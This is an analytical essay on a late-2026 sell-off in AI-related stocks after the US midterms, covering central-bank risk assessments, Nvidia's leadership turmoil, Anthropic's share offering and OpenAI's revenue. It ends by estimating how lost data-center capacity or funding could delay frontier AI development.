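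The IMF tested how banks around the world would cope with a severe downturn. Banks holding 22% of global bank assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% in the previous year's test. A bank below the minimum would have to raise capital or lend less when companies badly needed loans, though it wouldn't necessarily be insolvent. This was a general stress test, so the 22% isn't an estimate of the effect of an AI crash. The IMF wants regulators to limit how much banks can lend to AI companies and private credit funds, and to require banks to hold more capital against those loans.

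The Fed gave AI financing its own section for the first time. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, five times as much as in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of what highly rated companies outside finance had issued, up from less than 6%. On October 1, *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reported a much lower Bank of England figure of about $450 billion, but the two central banks may count different things.

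The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also asked 23 people at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms about the main threats to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them mentioned AI, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. So large a change would rarely happen by chance, even with so few people. Their answers covered cyberattacks by AI as well as share prices and financing, so not all of them were predicting a market crash.

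Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports the ECB's view that high earnings expectations and "extreme market concentration" in American technology could together lead to a sudden fall in prices. European investors are exposed through bonds as well as shares, because American technology companies have begun to borrow heavily in euros. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) adds that cheaper AI models could undermine the earnings that investors expect. This could happen even if no state restricted data centers.

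The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, came closest to explaining the recent price swings. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited uncertainty about the pace of data-center construction and about how much AI investment will earn, without trying to separate the two. The committee also found that known weaknesses in the financial system, such as stretched prices for risky assets, had amplified some market moves. That fits the idea that forced selling made the falls worse, but the committee was describing the months since July, not November 5 in particular.

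### Alarm, calm and the evidence from November

Nobody has a full picture of AI financing, which is the most worrying thing about it. Barr warned that when investors lose confidence, opacity makes a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". A lender who can't tell which funds hold bad AI loans may stop lending to any fund, as banks stopped lending to each other in 2007. Governments and central banks would also have less room to help than in earlier crises, because public debts are high and inflation makes it harder to cut rates.

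Most of the losses so far have fallen on shareholders. American banks reported capital close to record levels, and relatively few depended on funding that can disappear quickly. But banks still have large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets, such as bonds they bought when interest rates were low. Higher long-term rates would add to those losses, while a flight from AI shares into government bonds would reduce them.

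The case for calm is much stronger for the sell-off that actually happened. Treasury prices rose on November 5 and again on November 20. If leveraged investors had been desperate for cash during the sell-off, they would probably have sold government bonds too, as they did in March 2020, when even US Treasuries became hard to trade. Anthropic also completed a record share offering two weeks after the sell-off, which would have been very difficult in a financial crisis.

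The Bank of England found no serious strain in British funding markets either. The gap between buying and selling prices for British government bonds stayed within its historical range, and the repo market, where investors borrow cash against such bonds, worked well. Hedge funds had reduced their net borrowing there somewhat since July. The Bank found, however, that hedge funds cutting their debts had helped push up French bond yields, so forced selling was a problem in at least one market. But it linked the rise mainly to politics and public finances, and the effect on other markets was small.

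Strain was clearer among weak AI borrowers such as CoreWeave, which had stopped issuing unsecured debt. A neocloud failure could still spread through the circular deals, and the risk will grow if companies borrow as much as planned in 2027.

Problems could stay hidden longest in private credit. Many private credit funds estimate the value of their loans because the loans rarely trade, and they let investors withdraw only once a quarter. An investor who decided on November 5 to withdraw might not learn until the new year whether the fund would grant the request, and the fund would publish its figures even later.

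## What markets did in the following month

By November 11, four trading days after the sell-off, the Nasdaq Composite, the S&P 500 and the Dow were all higher than on election day. They then fell much further than they had on November 5. The Nasdaq had its lowest close on November 20, at 22,618, which was 18% below its October 6 record and close to the 20% drop that defines a bear market. On December 4 it closed at 24,187, about half a percent below its November 5 close.

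The closes in the table come mainly from daily market reports such as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). The closes for November 10, November 16 and December 3 were calculated from the next day's point changes.

| Date | Event | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Nasdaq compared with November 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 3 | Election day | 25,372 | 7,569 | +4.3% |
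| November 5 | The sell-off | 24,315 | 7,354 | |
| November 10 | CoreWeave reports after the close | 25,066 | 7,521 | +3.1% |
| November 11 | CoreWeave rises 24.7% | 25,466 | 7,619 | +4.7% |
| November 12 | Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia | 25,366 | 7,592 | +4.3% |
| November 13 | | 25,136 | 7,562 | +3.4% |
| November 16 | | 24,510 | 7,417 | +0.8% |
| November 17 | Nvidia reports after the close | 24,328 | 7,341 | +0.1% |
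| November 18 | | 24,430 | 7,324 | +0.5% |
| November 19 | | 23,879 | 7,176 | −1.8% |
| November 20 | Lowest close | 22,618 | 6,910 | −7.0% |
| November 23 | Huang returns | 24,090 | 7,237 | −0.9% |
| November 24 | | 23,734 | 7,201 | −2.4% |
| November 25 | | 23,586 | 7,183 | −3.0% |
| November 27 | Best week in more than a year ends | 24,130 | 7,298 | −0.8% |
| December 3 | | 24,773 | 7,406 | +1.9% |
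| December 4 | Report on OpenAI's revenue | 24,187 | 7,297 | −0.5% |

### The recovery up to November 11

The Nasdaq regained 81% of its November 5 loss by November 11, and about two thirds of that recovery came before CoreWeave published its results. Nvidia didn't lead the recovery, as its shares lost roughly a tenth of their value on November 9 and 10 after its board opened an investigation involving Huang.

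AI shares rose strongly on November 11 despite that day's report that Hinojosa wanted to suspend data-center construction in Texas, so political news doesn't explain the recovery. Investors may have decided they had overreacted to the election. The forced selling may also have ended, which would have let prices recover even if nobody had changed their mind.

The companies most exposed to data-center construction recovered less than the indexes did. On November 11 Nvidia closed at about $174, roughly 16% below its election-day level, although the investigation caused part of that loss. Micron and Sandisk each gained more than 11% that day, but they needed gains of 21% and 29%, respectively, to make up for their November 5 losses alone.

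### Why CoreWeave rose 24.7% in a day

CoreWeave's revenue for July to September was $3.66 billion, above the $3.55 billion analysts had expected, according to APA's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). The company also raised its 2026 revenue forecast from $12.4–13.2 billion to $13.0–13.3 billion. Its backlog of contracted revenue had grown to about $132.5 billion, from $104 billion at the end of June. EconoTimes reported that the company still lost $709 million in the quarter because of its large interest bill.

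CoreWeave's shares gained 24.7% even though revenue was only 3% better than expected and the middle of the forecast range rose by less than 3%. Such a large gain was possible because the company has so much debt. Lenders and landlords have first claim on about $52 billion of the business's value. If investors value the whole business at $80 billion, that leaves $28 billion for shareholders. If good results then lead investors to raise that value by about 9%, to $87 billion, the shareholders' part grows by 25%, to $35 billion. Debt magnifies losses in the same way, which helps explain why the shares lost more than 40% in October.

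The results were reassuring about demand, and they made it less likely that CoreWeave would run out of money soon. They don't show the election's effect, though, because the revenue came from data centers that were already running before the vote.

On November 12, Nebius, another neocloud, also reported sharply higher revenue, but its shares fell 16.8%. Huang had resigned that morning, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to Nebius's own results.

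### Huang's resignation

Nvidia's board announced on November 8 that it was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The board said it had no reason to believe national security or company secrets had been compromised, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member on November 12, and finance chief Colette Kress took over temporarily.

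Nvidia fell as much as 14% when trading opened but closed 4.3% lower, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 0.4%. Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom each gained more than 5%. Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital Management told Xinhua that customers would switch to other chips if Nvidia's were no longer the best, and that "the demand for the chips is not going down".

Nvidia's loss that day understates what the resignation cost it, because investors had seen it coming. Associated Press' *Drop for Nvidia's stock weighs on US market after Huang's resignation* (2026) connects the shares' earlier fall to doubts about whether Huang would stay. In general,

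move on the day = full effect × (1 − probability investors had already assigned to the event)

If losing Huang would reduce Nvidia's value by 15%, and investors had already put the chance at 70%, the shares would have lost 10.5 percentage points beforehand and only 4.5 on the day. These numbers are invented but close to what happened.

### Nvidia's strong results

On November 17 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier and about 6% more than analysts had expected. It forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, while analysts had expected $125 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). The shares rose in after-hours trading but fell on each of the next three days.

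Nvidia's results gave investors who doubted the return on AI spending little reason to change their minds. The revenue showed that customers were still buying chips, but not that the chips would pay for themselves. The results also couldn't settle the political question, because the quarter ended on October 25, before the election. The forecast ran only to January, and analysts expected limits on construction to matter mainly from 2028.

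By November 20 Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion, or roughly 12 times its annualized profit from the latest quarter. That was a low price for a company whose revenue had just doubled, so investors must have expected its profit to shrink or seen a serious risk that it would.

### The low on November 20

Between November 11 and 20 the Nasdaq Composite lost 11.2%, about twice its loss on November 5. The Dow, which had fallen 3.4% on November 5, lost 8.3%. This larger and broader decline began after the indexes had recovered to their election-day levels.

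Almost half of the Nasdaq's loss came on November 20, when it fell 5.3%. Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting, according to Xinhua. Most of Nvidia's fall came after the late morning, when it was down only 3.7%. Unlike on November 12, AMD and Broadcom fell too, each by more than 10%, as investors no longer treated Nvidia's troubles as an opportunity for its rivals.

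Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the S&P 500 had fallen for the seventh time in a row, its longest losing streak since the pandemic began in 2020. They wrote that the midterm results had worsened fears of a bubble, but they cited no new restriction that week.

### Huang's return and the best week in more than a year

On Monday, November 23, Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Huang. The shares rose 31.5%, their biggest daily gain since May 2003, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in market value, which accounts for about a third of the S&P 500's 4.7% rise. The Nasdaq Composite rose 6.5%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) reports that CoreWeave rose 22% and Micron about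 19%, while AMD, which stood to gain from a weaker Nvidia, rose less than 7%.

The end of Huang's absence was the nearest thing to an experiment that month, because it suddenly removed the suspected cause of a fall. Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 regained half of the previous week's loss. His absence had evidently mattered a great deal, but it probably accounted for less than half of the decline. Nvidia gained 31.5%, while undoing a 15% loss takes a rise of only 18%, so some of the gain was probably a rebound from Friday's panic or relief about the company in general.

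Huang's return also moved prices far more than his resignation had, probably in part because investors had expected him to go but not to come back. Lindsey Stewart, an analyst at Morningstar, called the return "almost as big a shock as his departure" in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang* (2026).

Tech stocks fell on November 24, the day after the rally. Nvidia lost 5.9% and CoreWeave nearly 12%, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) mentioned new tariffs as another worry. On November 25 the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% before recovering most of the loss. *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026) reports that stocks jumped in a short session on November 27, the day after Thanksgiving, and completed their best week in more than a year. The Nasdaq gained 1,512 points that week, 1,472 of them on Monday.

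Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management told Reuters that the rebound could last into the next week because "so much fast money has delevered out of tech". He meant that investors who trade quickly, often with borrowed money, had sold so much that they would now have to buy back in. He gave no figures, but if he was right, forced selling had made November's falls worse.

### The worst November since 2008

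Despite that week, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite were on track for their worst November since 2008. November is usually a good month for shares, so the comparison makes the losses sound more alarming than they were. By November 27 the Nasdaq had fallen 5.1% since the end of October, slightly less than its 5.2% fall in October. Revell (2026) reported in *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note* that the main indexes rose again on the last trading day.

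Reuters attributed the month's losses to fear of tougher AI regulation after the Democratic victory and to expectations of high interest rates. Fear of regulation was probably not the main cause. On November 11 the Nasdaq was 29 points above its level at the end of October and the S&P 500 was 39 points above, so all of November's net loss came later, during the turmoil at Nvidia.

Reuters could still be partly right. Fear of regulation may have kept prices lower than they would otherwise have been after CoreWeave's results, or made investors quicker to sell when bad news about Nvidia came out. Neither effect would be visible in closing prices.

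### The fall on December 4

By December 3 the Nasdaq was 1.9% above its November 5 close. It fell 2.4% on December 4, after a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was behind its revenue targets. Nvidia fell 7.8% and CoreWeave about 12%.

News agencies again offered several explanations. Xinhua put OpenAI in its headline but also reported that Nvidia was expected to file its quarterly report late, that senators had questioned Huang the day before about chips suspected of reaching China, and that employment had fallen. AP mainly cited doubts about AI profits, which the OpenAI report had increased.

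The evidence for the OpenAI explanation is unusually good. SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, had been up 15% in Tokyo but ended the day down 7%, a reversal AP attributes partly to the report. Tokyo closed before the US jobs figures came out, so those figures can't have caused the reversal. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, which also suggests that investors were worried about AI in particular. Nvidia's late filing probably explains part of its fall.

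### Why reasons given afterwards are weak evidence

Reporters have to explain a market's move the same evening, and they choose from the day's news. Suppose that five worries (interest rates, tariffs, the war, regulation and AI profits) each have a 50% chance of producing bad news on any given day. At least one of them will do so on

1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

of days. A reporter can therefore nearly always find a reason for a fall, whether or not it had any effect on prices. On the days when shares rise, the same bad news gets less attention.

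The Nasdaq lost 2.3% on November 19. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) blamed worries about further Federal Reserve rate increases, while *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, blamed worries that the AI boom might be over.

Neither agency's explanation is convincing. Shares of more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell that day, and consumer and health-care shares fell most, which fits worries about interest rates better than worries about AI. But the Fed minutes that worried investors had come out a day earlier, when the Nasdaq rose, and traders had already put the chance of a December rate increase at about 95%. Ten-year bond yields were also slightly lower than a week before. Two Fed officials did warn on November 19 that AI construction was adding to inflation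 or could overheat the economy, but such warnings were not new.

Reporters' explanations are more credible when the timing is precise, when the companies closest to the news move most, or when prices recover after the supposed cause goes away. SoftBank's reversal meets the first two conditions, and Huang's return meets the third fairly well. The election explanation for November 5 is weaker. The timing of Tokyo's fall on election night fits it, but New York's worst losses came a day late, and prices recovered while the supposed cause remained.

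### What the month says about November 5

The Nasdaq closed on December 4 near its November 5 level, after rising 4.7% above it and falling 7% below it. News unrelated to state permits caused most of those moves, so the December 4 close does not show that investors were right on November 5 about the election.

The index was also too volatile that month for its final level to be much use in measuring the election's effect. If the index typically moves 2% a day in either direction, its typical move over the 20 trading days after November 5 is 2% × √20, or about 9%. An election effect of 3% or 4% could have lasted all month or disappeared within days, and the index could have ended at the same level in either case.

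Individual share prices are a little more informative. According to Bloomberg figures that EconoTimes reported on November 20, Nebius and IREN had each fallen more than 35% and CoreWeave 18%, while Broadcom had risen 6%. Nebius and IREN were among the companies whose projects Microsoft was watching more closely because of delays, so their larger losses fit the worries about neoclouds' contracts and debts. Fear of a general halt to construction should have hurt Broadcom too, although Broadcom may have gained enough from Nvidia's troubles to offset the damage.

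A better test of the political explanation will come in January, when the new governors take office and the Texas Legislature meets. Investors can then react to actual decisions in Austin. If the limits matter as much as investors seemed to think on November 5, shares of companies with many unapproved Texas sites should move the most.

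## Whether the shock could slow frontier AI development

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, need ever more computing power, or compute. Their existing chips keep running when share prices fall, so a sell-off can slow these companies only if they, or the firms that supply their data centers, end up with less money to spend on compute. The election could also slow them by leaving fewer places to install the chips they can afford.

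### How long each route takes

Most of the lead times in the table come from *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Step | Usual lag | What was already fixed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices change the cost of new money | Same day | Interest on existing fixed-rate loans |
| A lab raises money | Weeks, or many months if investors stop buying | Cash already in the bank |
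| The lab turns money into compute | Almost none to rent a small amount, half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips | Signed computing contracts |
| States change their rules | January at the earliest, and possibly the end of May in Texas | Permits already issued |
| A developer builds the site | 1–2 years, or 2–3 for the largest sites and their power plants | About three quarters of the 2027 capacity in the leading states |
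| The lab trains and releases a model | Several more months | |

If Texas refuses a permit in early 2027, it blocks a data center that would have opened in 2028 or 2029, and users would notice a missing or weaker model even later. Chip production would take even longer to change. If falling share prices led chipmakers to delay expansion, the lost output would start to matter about two years later if they had put off upgrading a factory, and four to five years later if they had put off building a new one.

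A change in funding can have a faster effect, but only on compute that a lab hasn't yet contracted for. ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already signed leases and other deals that oblige it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it within 12 months. Such contracts entitle a lab to compute, but it has to pay even if its revenue disappoints. For the first year or so, a financial shock would threaten a lab's solvency more than its supply of chips.

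### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the market fell, so its offering tested whether a leading lab could still raise money. On November 6, BNN Bloomberg's *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026), a Reuters report, described doubts that the company could start presenting the offering to investors the following week. Some potential buyers thought the proposed $1.5 trillion valuation was at the high end. Because growth had slowed in recent months, they were also waiting for October's revenue, which Anthropic had left blank in its filing.

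Anthropic went ahead with the offering on November 19, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion, the largest offering on record. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so investors who had pressed for a discount seem to have got little of one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) gives the size as $93.5 billion. The difference matches the extra 15% of shares that banks can usually sell in a large offering.

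Anthropic's shares rose 17% on the first day and fell as low as $85.12 on the second. They dropped below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they traded at roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price. These swings came too late to change how much cash Anthropic received.

A lower share price would have done Anthropic little damage. It raised $81 billion by selling about 5.4% of the company. It could have raised the same amount by selling 6% at a price 10% lower, or about 10% at half the price. A lab would be much worse off if nobody would buy new shares at any reasonable price. According to ABC News, nearly 400 companies went public in the United States in 2021 and only 71 in 2022. When tariffs upset the market in April 2025, the ticket seller StubHub and the payments company Klarna postponed their offerings by about five months. During a delay that long, Anthropic would have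 had to cover around $29 billion of computing costs from its existing cash, its customers or lenders.

The sell-off may even have made Anthropic more eager to go ahead. Borrowing had become more expensive, and the new governors wouldn't take office until January, so waiting carried risks too.

This is good evidence that outside funding was still available two weeks after November 5, but it covers only one company, perhaps the one investors liked best. Nvidia had agreed to buy an estimated $10 billion of Anthropic's stock after the offering, so some of the new money came from a supplier. The $81 billion covers the next year's commitments but only 9% of the $900 billion, so Anthropic still needs fast revenue growth or more outside money for the rest.

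### OpenAI's revenue and reserves

OpenAI was having a harder time. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The target was therefore about $62 billion. (Annualized revenue takes the sales of a short period, such as a month, and extends them to a year. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it does this.)

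The *Wall Street Journal*, which reported these figures, attributes the flat revenue partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model in mid-November, when revenue had already been flat for about six weeks. The sell-off is an even less likely cause, since more than half of the two months had passed by November 5 and a fall in Nvidia's shares gives companies no reason to cancel their chatbot subscriptions. Competition looks more plausible. Anthropic has won many business customers, and Google's new Neon model has been taking market share since late November. OpenAI replied that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising was growing quickly.

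OpenAI was also struggling to raise $20 billion from private investors, even after reducing the amount and the valuation it wanted. The fall in AI shares may have contributed, because investors compare private companies' valuations with those of public ones. But Anthropic raised four times as much in the same month, so investors were still willing to fund a frontier lab, and their doubts seem to have been about OpenAI in particular.

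OpenAI isn't about to run out of money. It expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told *Fortune* that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last almost three years at the 2026 rate, or about 15 months if the yearly shortfall doubles in 2027 and again in 2028.

A setback for OpenAI would slow frontier AI as a whole less than it slows OpenAI. If customers leave for Anthropic or Google, their spending will pay for chips there. In November, people worried that falling share prices would leave a lab short of money. With the news of December 4, a lab's disappointing revenue lowered share prices instead.

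### Construction since the vote

Evidence about the building route is thinner, because the new officials hadn't taken office by early December and the published counts of canceled projects mostly cover the months before the vote. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) uses figures from the data provider Relae to report that local opposition stopped 16 US data centers, worth about $64 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments rejected seven of the 16 and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a year-over-year increase or decrease this large about one time in ten.

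Cancellations in 2026 had reached at least $260 billion by November 8, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026), which notes that the total measures money and not computing capacity. The total would represent roughly 5 gigawatts if it includes chips, at a cost of about $50 billion a gigawatt, or about 17 gigawatts if it covers only buildings and power equipment, at perhaps $15 billion a gigawatt.

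Voters approved more restrictions than the first counts showed. By December 1, voters in 13 states had passed 55 local data center measures, 52 of which limit development, according to *Data center development in flux after midterm election results* (Owens, 2026).

Microsoft's reasons for pulling back from Nscale predate the vote. It turned down the extra 700 megawatts in Texas months before Nscale filed for its share offering in September, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). Nscale was discussing that capacity with several other large customers, so the site may still go ahead. Two weeks before the vote, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* that Microsoft had left the British project. The wait for a power connection had pushed the expected supply date into the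 2030s. IREN, whose Texas site was already late, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI revenue into 2027.

The hyperscalers' current plans are hard to judge because they last gave spending forecasts in October, before the sell-off. The best later indication is Nvidia's forecast of November 17, which was higher than analysts expected. Customers evidently hadn't cut their orders for the next few months, though this is weak evidence about spending in 2028.

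A shortage of electricity could limit construction more than the new governors do. Morgan Stanley estimates that US developers could be 32 gigawatts short of power by 2028, while UBS estimates that pauses put about 19 gigawatts of capacity at risk. These shortfalls partly overlap. Suppose developers want to open 60 gigawatts of data centers but can get turbines and transformers for only 40. If states block 15 gigawatts of sites, 45 remain, and developers can send all the equipment to those. The blocked sites would delay developers and cost them money, but wouldn't reduce the total capacity built. However, developers can't move a grid connection to another state, and a site there may face a long wait for its own.

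Even capacity due in 2027 could be delayed. An earlier estimate that EconoTimes cites puts 10 to 15 gigawatts of it at risk, or between a quarter and two fifths of the 38 gigawatts due that year. But many of those delays would have happened whoever won.

A long freeze across several large states would be harder to avoid. In August, BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas pause alone put 20% of the US pipeline at risk of delay, and warned that the risk would grow the longer the pause lasted (Walton 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). Barkin and colleagues looked at 13 states that account for 43.5 gigawatts, or 70%, of the capacity they expect in 2028. Ten of those states elected a governor in November.

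### How much delay a loss of capacity implies

A lab whose compute is growing quickly soon makes up for a one-time loss. If its compute multiplies by a factor *G* each year and it loses a fraction *f* of what it had planned, it reaches each planned level late by

delay in years = ln[1 ÷ (1 − *f*)] ÷ ln *G*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the company would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

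| Share of planned compute lost | Delay at 2.2-fold growth | Delay at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 months | 1.5 months |
| 10% | 1.6 months | 3.1 months |
| 20% | 3.4 months | 6.6 months |
| 30% | 5.4 months | 10.6 months |
| 50% | 10.5 months | 20.5 months |

UBS's 19 gigawatts would be about 19% of the 96 gigawatts that Barkin and colleagues count for 2027 and 2028 together. The loss would be a smaller share of all capacity, because older data centers will still be running. But newer chips do more computing per gigawatt, so the share of computing lost would be larger than the share of power. A loss of somewhat less than 20% seems a reasonable upper estimate, which implies a delay of up to about three months if growth is fast or six if it is slow. This assumes that the states block everything UBS considers at risk, no developer moves elsewhere, and frontier labs lose as much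 as everyone else. Labs with plenty of money could outbid other customers and lose less.

The same table can be used to estimate the delay a revenue shortfall could cause. OpenAI's missing revenue is about $12 billion a year, or about 13% of the roughly $90 billion the company seems to spend. If it had to cut its compute by the same share, it would fall two to four months behind its plan. It could instead draw on its reserves and avoid any delay for now.

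How far AI progress depends on compute is less certain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets out a simple model. An AI system's ability depends on *A* × *C*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *C* is the compute used for training. Algorithms improve according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute available for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Training compute and algorithms then both depend on how fast compute grows, so halving that rate eventually halves the speed of progress.

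A one-time loss has a milder effect. In this model, if a lab's compute runs three months behind plan but grows as fast as before, its AI systems end up at most three months behind, because the lab keeps the algorithms it has already found. Slower growth is much worse. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, its logarithmic growth rate is about half as high, so progress that would have taken two years takes almost four. The election would have to slow construction year after year to do that much harm.

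The model may exaggerate the effect of compute, because it leaves out the people who do the research. If ten times as much compute for experiments makes research only 2.5 times as fast, losing 20% of that compute slows research on algorithms by about 8%. But AI systems do a growing share of this work, and they may make compute more of a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the skeptics' argument that even unlimited AI researchers would eventually slow down if their supply of compute were fixed. Once they had made every experiment as efficient as possible, they would need more experiments to find each new idea.

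Labs can also protect their research by giving customers less compute. A lab that uses 20% of its compute for training and loses a fifth of the total can keep training at the same scale by raising that share to 25%. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by shifting compute this way. But the shift reduces revenue, and demand was already outrunning supply in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

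National totals may also obscure the capacity that matters most, since the largest training runs need a few enormous sites. A permit for one giant campus in Texas could affect frontier development more than dozens of bans in Ohio towns. The record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a lab that gets a site with half the planned computing capacity is about seven months behind on that measure.

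### Who expects a slowdown, and who wants one

Well before the election, Epoch AI already expected compute growth to slow. It argued that as projects get larger, investors will spend in stages and see what each stage earns before deciding on the next. It also estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. The November sell-off looks like one of these reassessments, and a result like OpenAI's flat revenue could make investors hesitate. However, the record size of a single site was still doubling every seven months in June 2026, so the expected slowdown wasn't yet visible in that measure. Builders can also work faster than forecasters expect, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years.

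O'Rourke and Ives disagree about how long construction will stay slow, but the answer matters less for AI models in 2027 than for those in 2029.

Some people would welcome a delay. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that researchers and governments could prepare. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centers, arguing that it would give democracy a chance to catch up. If safety researchers and regulators need time more than they need the newest models, even a three-month delay could be useful.

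But a shortage of sites or money is a clumsy way to make AI safer. It affects a hospital's cloud account as well as a dangerous training run, and labs would probably give their remaining compute to their most advanced models. A lab short of cash also has more reason to release a model early and less to spend on safety work that earns nothing. Advocates of a pause usually want one that governments can enforce on every lab and use for a purpose. A moratorium that ends when a developer promises to pay for its own power lines would not meet either condition.

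Others fear that a slowdown would help China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presented AI as a race and called for faster permits, warning that China had expanded its electricity grid while American capacity stagnated. If Chinese labs are six months behind, a freeze that delays only American labs by three months would halve the American lead. That could matter greatly if a small lead decides who first builds a much more powerful system.

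This argument holds only if American companies can't use their chips anywhere else. They could put some of them abroad, unless Trump's proposed ban on building there takes effect. US export controls limit how many could go to Chinese buyers.
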